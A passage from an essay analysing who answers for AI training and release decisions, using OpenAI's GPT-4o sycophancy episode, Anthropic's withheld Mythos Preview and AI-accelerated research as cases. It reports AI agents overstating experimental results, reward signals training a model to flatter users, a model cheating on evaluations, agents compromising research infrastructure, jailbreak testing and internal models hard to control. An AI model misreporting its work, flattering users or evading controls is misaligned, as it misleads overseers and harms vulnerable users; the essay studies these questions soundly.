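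If agents repeated every experiment equally often, the ranking would stay the same, because every score would be inflated by about the same amount. The manager could still misjudge a new method against the company's existing one if the existing method's score came from a single run. Fable 5's write-up could have led to this kind of mistake, because it presented a method that did nothing as an improvement.

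Managers have always relied on summaries, and human researchers also exaggerate, but a manager can often allow for a colleague's known habits. Checking the work is a familiar remedy, and it is how Epoch's staff discovered the problem. To make the manager's choice depend on the methods again, a company could log every run automatically, attach the number of runs to each result, and have someone else repeat the promising experiments a fixed number of times.

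Owen and Bye conclude that a human would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which reduces the benefit of using the agent. At OpenAI, where agents already ran for about three times as long as people worked, checking everything would take up much of the time the agents save. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article based on two case studies, notes that agents have made progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Managers are more likely to miss mistakes on open-ended questions, where checking a write-up may take as much judgement as doing the research.

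### Who answers for the training choice

No known public account identifies who approves the training choices that follow from agents' results. The closest is a sentence in OpenAI's September report, which states that people still choose what to work on, "judge which ideas and results to pursue", and decide whether to expand, pause or release systems. OpenAI does not give these people's roles there or describe how they approve choices. Techkoll's *OpenAI publicerar egna mätningar av hur kodningsagenter påverkar AI-forskningen* (2026), a Swedish news item, mentions another text from November on managing risk from training to deployment. Techkoll's summary lists safeguards such as sealed test environments and monitoring, but no approvers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that "humans are still central to AI development", but people could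 be central to the work and still have only formal control over its direction.

OpenAI has shown that it can stop training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August it imposed further restrictions because its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI was responding to serious reasons, which is evidence of tracking where security is concerned. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the restrictions did little to slow OpenAI's training overall.

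Most selection in research is much less visible than a pause after a security breach, and an agent may do it before a manager sees anything. If an agent tries fifty ideas and reports the best three, it has rejected the other forty-seven by itself. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced, which suggests that people still do most of the planning. But the amount of text is a weak measure of who decides, because an agent can abandon an experiment in one line.

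The tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, but such delegation can split them between two people. The researcher who started the agents may know how they got a result but see the training decision as the manager's responsibility. The manager accepts that responsibility but knows only what is in the write-up. They are then in much the same position as the programmers and commanders of the autonomous weapon.

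This need not create a responsibility gap. Like the executive who never asked for the full safety results, a manager who never asked for the log of runs may be responsible for that choice. Holding the manager responsible is less fair if the agents produce more than the manager could check. Responsibility may then lie with whoever decided how much research to delegate and how many people to keep to check it, if they understood what the agents' reports were likely to leave out.

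*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Pachocki presumably understands the technology as well as anyone, but his general warning to the industry does not establish who at OpenAI would refuse a particular training run, or whether that person would see more than an agent's summary of the evidence for the run.

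## GPT-4o: an update, its rollback and the model's retirement

OpenAI has published little about who approves its training choices, but it has described one release in unusual detail. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the model became so flattering that the company reversed the update within days. In August it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users when people objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was at issue throughout.

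### How the update became flattering

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. Engineers first give the model good answers to imitate. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe, and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

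The April update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that together raised the weight of user ratings from zero to 40%, by 20 percentage points each, would both pass if tested alone, but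 combined they would train the model to flatter.

A thumbs-up is a proxy for how helpful an answer is. It records that someone liked the answer at the time, which often, but not always, means it was helpful. OpenAI admitted in its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to OpenAI, nobody set out to make the model flattering, and the Model Spec discouraged flattery. If so, the update is a real case of what Darwin called unconscious selection.

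### Could the testers have stopped the release?

Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. But some expert testers, who try each model by hand, reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

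OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, had stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

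OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem in its channel but never recorded it as a formal objection. For the tracking condition, it matters what the decision-makers had heard. Either they had heard only that the model felt odd and failed to find out why before launching it, or they had heard that it was sycophantic, which was the decisive reason not to release it, and released it anyway.

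On either account, somebody at OpenAI could have refused to launch the update, and the testers' doubts led the company to consider refusing. But the testers could only advise. Bad A/B test results would probably have stopped the launch. While the results stayed good, the testers probably could not have stopped it even if they had objected more strongly. OpenAI reviewed general behaviour less formally than dangerous abilities such as hacking, for which it had written thresholds. It later promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B test results are good, which suggests that such evidence had seldom been enough before.

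The A/B test gave little independent evidence that the model was better. It counted thumbs-up ratings and preferences, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please users in training would please users in the trial too. One can defend trusting many users over a few employees, since testers are sometimes wrong and a company that let every hunch stop a launch would release very little. But these testers were the people best placed to notice that the ratings no longer reflected what OpenAI wanted.

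OpenAI's third option was to postpone the launch and test for sycophancy. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. Tracking failed for flattery in this release, though the same process may have tracked reasons about coding or malicious use quite well.

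### The rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, and some posted absurd examples. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI monitored this feedback along with its own data, and by Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

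A board that approves a bad model and withdraws it a few days later is more responsive than one that never withdraws it. If we assess OpenAI's process over a week instead of at launch, the outcome changed in response to a good reason. Companies cannot foresee every fault, and some appear only when millions of people use a model. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o about 105 days after the update's rollout began. If the update had stayed in place until then, users would have had it about twenty times as long.

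A late correction should count for more the more harm it still prevents. If a flaw does the same small amount of damage every day, removing it after five days prevents nearly all of the damage. Bad advice about a cafe may do little harm if the user hears better advice a week later. But OpenAI acknowledged that the update could also reinforce negative emotions and encourage impulsive actions, and a correction cannot undo what someone has already been encouraged to do. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a rare effect could have reached many of them in a few days.

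A correction also depends on someone noticing the fault. Extreme flattery is easy to notice and mock, but people who enjoy milder flattery have no reason to complain. Someone whose delusions a chatbot encourages may be especially unlikely to report it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

The version that OpenAI restored had this milder problem. It dated from late March and was known internally as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had included it among recent updates that were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because that would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG remained the default for roughly another 100 days. The New York Times (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations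 with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how much harm any one version did.

OpenAI was also responding to reasons when it kept GG, since better mathematics and coding helped many users. But it had little way to learn how strong the reasons against GG were. So its correction after release tracked the reasons against conspicuous flattery within days, but took several months to track those against ordinary flattery, if it did at all.

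### The new release rules in practice

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as formal grounds for blocking a launch. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

Later releases show that OpenAI has measured and published more. The *GPT-5 System Card*, a report issued with the model in August 2025, lists less sycophancy among the advances. In October 2025 the company updated the default version of GPT-5 after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluations, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, from 2026, covers mental health and adds tests of how the model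 behaves with teenagers. By November 2026, several dated updates had their own entries in *Deployment safety*, the company's list of safety documents. By contrast, the sycophantic update of April 2025 had received only a short notice in the *Model Release Notes*, which described "subtle changes to the way it responds".

The new tests have limits, because a model could flatter people a good deal without violating policy. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's blog review of the system card for a model released in 2026, found no improvement on the mental health and emotional measures, and objected that they checked only for policy violations.

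From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, another habit that the company failed to catch for several generations of models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this partly to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, during which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced only 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, and training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI switched the personality off in March 2026. The habit was harmless, and nobody would have blocked a launch over it. But as with flattery, a reward signal had produced a trait that nobody chose, and a test for sycophancy would not have found it.

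The clearest evidence that the new rule works would be a popular model that OpenAI held back because of its behaviour. The release notes contain no such case, though they would not normally mention a launch that never happened. In June 2025, according to the notes, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. This time OpenAI acted without needing public ridicule, but it again made the correction after release.

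OpenAI also has commercial reasons not to apply the rule strictly. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If a future version flatters people slightly and raises the number of daily users, blocking it would mean giving up some of that growth.

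### Withdrawal and return

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison's (2025) *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* pointed out that users lost the old models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no notice period. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which lets them build OpenAI's models into their own products. Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry* reported that OpenAI mentioned the removal only in passing at the launch event, while an employee showed how GPT-5 could write a eulogy for the old models.

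OpenAI said it wanted to simplify ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users, many of whom found the menu of models confusing. Some users objected strongly because they had come to rely on GPT-4o for creative work or company and found GPT-5 cold. The next day Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it back. Turley admitted in TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025) that not keeping GPT-4o for at least a while had been "a miss", and said the strength of users' attachment had surprised him.

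The speed of the reversal might seem to show good tracking, because OpenAI learned that it had overlooked an important reason and changed its decision within a day. People who depend on a product have a reasonable claim to some warning before they lose it, and a sudden loss could harm someone who relied on a chatbot for emotional support.

But the reversal favoured some people's reasons over others'. Free users could be as attached to GPT-4o as subscribers, and as distressed to lose it, but they did not get it back. The cost of running old models may explain the restriction, though it still made access depend on whether someone paid rather than on how much they needed time to adjust.

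In reversing its decision, OpenAI also gave little weight to the reasons for removing GPT-4o. Days before launching GPT-5, it had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. GPT-5 was less validating, and a later comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better at detecting mental health problems. Users who missed GPT-4o's warmth were more likely to campaign than people harmed by its agreeableness. OpenAI could have answered the complaint about notice by restoring the model for a fixed period. Instead, Altman wrote that the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it, so the decision again depended on how much people liked the model.

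### Retirement

In October 2025 Altman said publicly that GPT-4o was harming some users, but promised that paying adults would keep it for the time being. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. In August 2025 Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but users got 15 days. OpenAI later gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for the o3 model.

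In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials had also found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models (republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*).

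The 0.1% figure understates the demand for GPT-4o. The Journal calculated that it could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Only users who paid at least $20 a month could choose GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If, say, one user in twenty had access, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. A count of users also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to each of them. One man told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

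Users protested again. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and Fortune (2026) reported that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman. OpenAI did not give way this time. The differences between the two protests help to identify what it was responding to. By February the alternatives were better, most users had moved on, and the evidence of harm had grown. A judge had also just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing that involved users of ChatGPT.

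OpenAI may therefore have retired the model because it was harmful, because few customers would leave, or because the lawsuits had made it expensive to keep. The plaintiffs' lawyers credit the lawsuits. If they are right, the decision could still meet the tracking condition, since one purpose of holding people responsible is to give them a motive to prevent harm. But OpenAI's conduct in August gives some reason to doubt that it would have retired an equally harmful model that a fifth of its users still chose.

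The retirement was also only partial. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and the API would continue to offer it. Outside developers could therefore keep supplying a model that OpenAI had decided to move its own users away from.

### Apologies and responsibility

OpenAI has apologised readily. It wrote of the April update that "we fell short" and that interpreting feedback correctly was its responsibility. Altman told reporters that the company had "totally screwed up some things" in launching GPT-5, according to Fortune (2025), and in a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* he called the sudden removal of old models a mistake. These statements accept fault after the event, but they do not satisfy the tracing condition, because a company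 can apologise sincerely for a risk that none of its decision-makers understood beforehand.

The members of Model Behavior probably understood the risk of the April release best, but they could not stop the launch. Turley oversaw the update, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report whether he made the final decision or what he had heard from the testers. Whoever decided was in a position to understand the risk, since the company had considered the testers' doubts and had warned against sycophancy in its own Model Spec. Responsibility may well trace back to that person, but OpenAI named nobody in its explanation, so outsiders cannot confirm it. Because the testers' objections did not change the outcome, OpenAI's control over flattery in that release was only formal, even if the tracing condition was met.

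The rollback meets the conditions better than the update did, because by then the people in charge knew what was wrong, and Turley later discussed the episode on the record. OpenAI probably had substantive control over the extreme flattery it removed. It had much less control over the milder flattery it restored, because it could not yet see how that was affecting vulnerable users.

Turley's surprise in August suggests that he had not understood how withdrawing GPT-4o would affect users, though he could have. In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI's staff had debated the risks of Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology, whose users were distressed when it began charging for erotic messages. OpenAI had also studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT with researchers at MIT, surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month. The tracing condition requires only that someone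 be in a position to understand, so it may have been met. The tracking condition was not met, because OpenAI took no account of users' attachment when it withdrew the model and too little account of the harm when it brought the model back.

Of these decisions, the retirement was most plausibly under substantive control. Altman had described both the harm and the attachment months earlier, he had the authority to keep the model, and staff had prepared for users to be upset. But OpenAI has not fully explained the decision in public. Its announcement did not mention the difficulty of containing harm, and when Fortune asked for comment, a spokesperson referred it to the announcement. If the Journal's sources are right, the company withheld one of its main reasons from the people affected.

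*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, citing the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco the same day, and Florida had sued in June. No court has yet decided these allegations. Most of the claims are against the company, but at least one earlier suit also names Altman. If the cases go to trial, they could reveal who knew about the testers' doubts and who overruled them. A judgment against OpenAI would make the company pay, but it would satisfy the tracing condition only if the evidence identified someone who had understood the risk, or could have understood it, before the release.

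## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld from general release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it would not make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because criminals could use its hacking skills. Anthropic made this decision before any general release, whereas OpenAI reversed its flattering update only after the public had used it. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against such misuse. Of the company decisions on record, the April restriction has perhaps the best claim to substantive control.

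### The evidence behind the restriction

Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). They would use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

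Outside testers confirmed much of this. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, directed the model to attack vulnerable test networks, and it carried out multi-stage attacks that would take human professionals days. In three of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack that no other model had completed.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model of the same period, was about three months ahead.

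The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so part of the rise may have come from people searching more. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic may have overstated the model's skill at finding flaws, but the danger it cited was real. Epoch concluded that if such a model were widely available, everyone would probably have to repair software much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

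### Had the tests come out otherwise

Anthropic sold other models to the public in the same months, and they were worse at hacking. In a test of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8, which was on general sale, succeeded 16.6% of the time. If Anthropic's decisions tracked the danger, one would expect it to withhold the more dangerous model, as it did.

The comparison is imperfect because the models differed in other ways. Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it generated. These prices were more than twice what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5. If the price reflects the cost of running the model, a shortage of computing power might have kept the launch small anyway.

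No written rule required the restriction. In the model's system card, Anthropic says the decision does not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. Under that policy, Anthropic assesses the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research in the card. Hacking is not a separate category, though OpenAI already had written thresholds for it.

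This counts partly in Anthropic's favour. People at the company noticed and acted on a danger that their policy had not singled out, and an automatic test could not have done that. But the policy would not have stopped them from launching the model if they had given the danger less weight, and later executives could launch despite such a danger without breaking the policy.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* compares the restriction with OpenAI's decision to delay the release of GPT-2, an early language model that proved harmless. OpenAI acted out of general caution because it did not know what effect cheap machine-written text would have. Anthropic could point to specific flaws in specific programs, which makes it easier to say what evidence would have changed its decision. If the model had found only flaws that other tools could find and exploit equally well, Anthropic's stated reason for withholding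 it would no longer have held.

### Commercial motives

Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* reports that some people saw the restriction as posturing before Anthropic's share sale. A commentary from CEPA, a policy institute, attributes some of the alarm to a public relations campaign meant to support regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. But Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

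The restriction benefited Anthropic commercially by bringing it publicity and closer ties with some of the largest software companies, which might later pay for the model. In March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely. Either concern about such attacks or a desire for influence in Washington could explain the warnings.

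A mixed motive is compatible with tracking as long as the danger made a difference to the outcome, and it probably did. If Mythos Preview had been just as good at programming but useless for hacking, Anthropic would have had every reason to sell it widely, as it sold its other models. It is less clear what Anthropic would have done if holding the model back had been expensive. The restriction on this class of model lasted nine weeks and brought the company much praise, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if adequate safeguards took two years and a rival was taking its customers.

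### What changed by June

Anthropic did not remove the hacking ability. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use and which did slightly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If they detect hacking, most kinds of biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

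In April Anthropic had said that it hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous outputs, so it stated its condition before it knew the result. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management, told Fortune that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it felt more confident in its safeguards. But Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

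To test the classifiers, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic launched the model anyway. It argued that nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks, and that the aim is to make them slow and costly enough to catch. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had not published how slow or costly they had to be, so it is hard to say what result would have postponed the launch.

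Unfavourable evidence did change what Fable 5 would answer. Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough, so it blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. It wrote that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. The restrictions on the model seem to have tracked the reasons against releasing it better than the release date did.

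On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do the same.

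If Anthropic is right, the discovery gave little reason to withdraw Fable 5 in particular. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objects that the order gave no details of the security concern. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fortune reported that the letter allowing this did not mention any change for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. According to Fortune, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. His wording is too vague to show whether the government was responding to the jailbreak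 or to something else.

### Withheld from the public and used inside the company

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced the restriction. Anthropic was worried enough that the model might damage its internal systems to hold a 24-hour review before giving them access, which it had never done before. The review was a real opportunity to refuse internal use, but a day is a short time for testing, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

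Withholding a model from the public does not necessarily lower its fitness much. Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview and had a stronger model of the same class ready by June. A withheld model can also influence later models by writing the code that trains them, running experiments or producing text for them to learn from. Part of Mythos Preview's training data came from other models. The restriction removed the public's influence over the model's fitness but not Anthropic's.

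If the company is withholding the model because criminals might misuse it, keeping it inside the company deals with most of the problem, provided nobody steals it. If the concern is that the model itself may act against its developers' wishes, internal use is dangerous too, because the model has access to the systems on which they build its successors.

By November the second worry had become common at Anthropic and OpenAI. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future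 models for internal use only.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Its concession about internal models is important because a company could refuse to sell every dangerous model it trained while those models did more and more of the design work on the next ones.

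### Who decides that a threshold is met

Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy tied each threshold of dangerous ability to a required level of protection. Since February 2026 the policy has given more weight to an overall judgement of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports, though Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed the thresholds. Crossing a threshold need not stop a release, because Anthropic may decide that its existing protections keep the risk low.

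When a new model is significantly more capable than the ones in the last Risk Report, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the model changes the report's analysis. Anthropic's account of these steps includes no right to appeal the officer's decision, though the board presumably has the last word, as in any company. Anthropic is vaguer about the April restriction, writing only that "we decided" to release the model to a small number of partners.

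Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that these determinations depend heavily on judgement. Mythos Preview scored so highly on many of the most objective tests that they no longer showed how dangerous it was, so Anthropic had to rely on noisy trends and its staff's impressions. The company also admitted finding oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

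Outsiders see part of the evidence. METR, which had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a user survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though Anthropic removed nothing.

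### The threshold for accelerated research

The threshold for automated research is the clearest test of the policy so far. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July, under which Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI itself rather than, say, more computing power.

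Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR was able to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it possible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

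METR based this partly on unusual access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They estimated that since October 2025 the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

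The data were too uncertain to show whether Anthropic was above or below 2 in August. The verdict depended on how the person making it handled that uncertainty, most of which was left out of the public version of the report.

Readers cannot check METR's own conclusion either. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety reason, since faster rivals would add to the danger that the threshold is about, but the removal also protects trade secrets. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but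 accepted them in exchange for getting the report, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

The tracking condition also requires that responsiveness to reasons be verifiable. METR could verify some of Anthropic's reasoning, but the public has to trust METR. This is better than trusting the company alone, though it depends on Anthropic continuing to give evaluators access.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

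The determination changed as the evidence grew, which is some sign of tracking. However, a determination is only a step towards deciding which models to train. If Anthropic still trained the same models on the same schedule, the threshold would be only advisory.

### Who holds power and who answers

Anthropic's share filing of 26 October 2026 sets out who could overrule its managers. Fortune reported that month that public shareholders would have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders can give away their wealth without losing this vote, and each has pledged to donate 80% of their stake. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.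 The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

This structure makes it easier for Anthropic to refuse a release. Shareholders who wanted it to sell a dangerous model could not outvote the founders or choose most of the board, so pressure from them would be a poor excuse for releasing one. Anthropic could still cite competition from other developers or its need for money to pay for computing power.

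Tracing requires more than the power to refuse. The trustees can change the board, but they may not understand what a model's test results leave out. The specialists who ran the hacking tests understood the results, but may have had no say in the release. The Responsible Scaling Officer is better placed, because the officer receives the specialists' findings and knows that the final determination is the officer's to make. But Anthropic did not use its Responsible Scaling Policy to restrict Mythos Preview, so the officer's role under that policy does not establish who made the decision.

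Among people named in public, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most likely to meet both requirements. Brinsa reports that in September Amodei called on the industry to slow down and named AI's growing part in building its successors as his first concern. A chief executive who had read the private findings would understand the danger and would almost certainly know that others would hold him responsible. The tracing condition requires only that such a person exist, and one very probably did, although Anthropic has not published what Amodei saw before the April decision or whether he made it.

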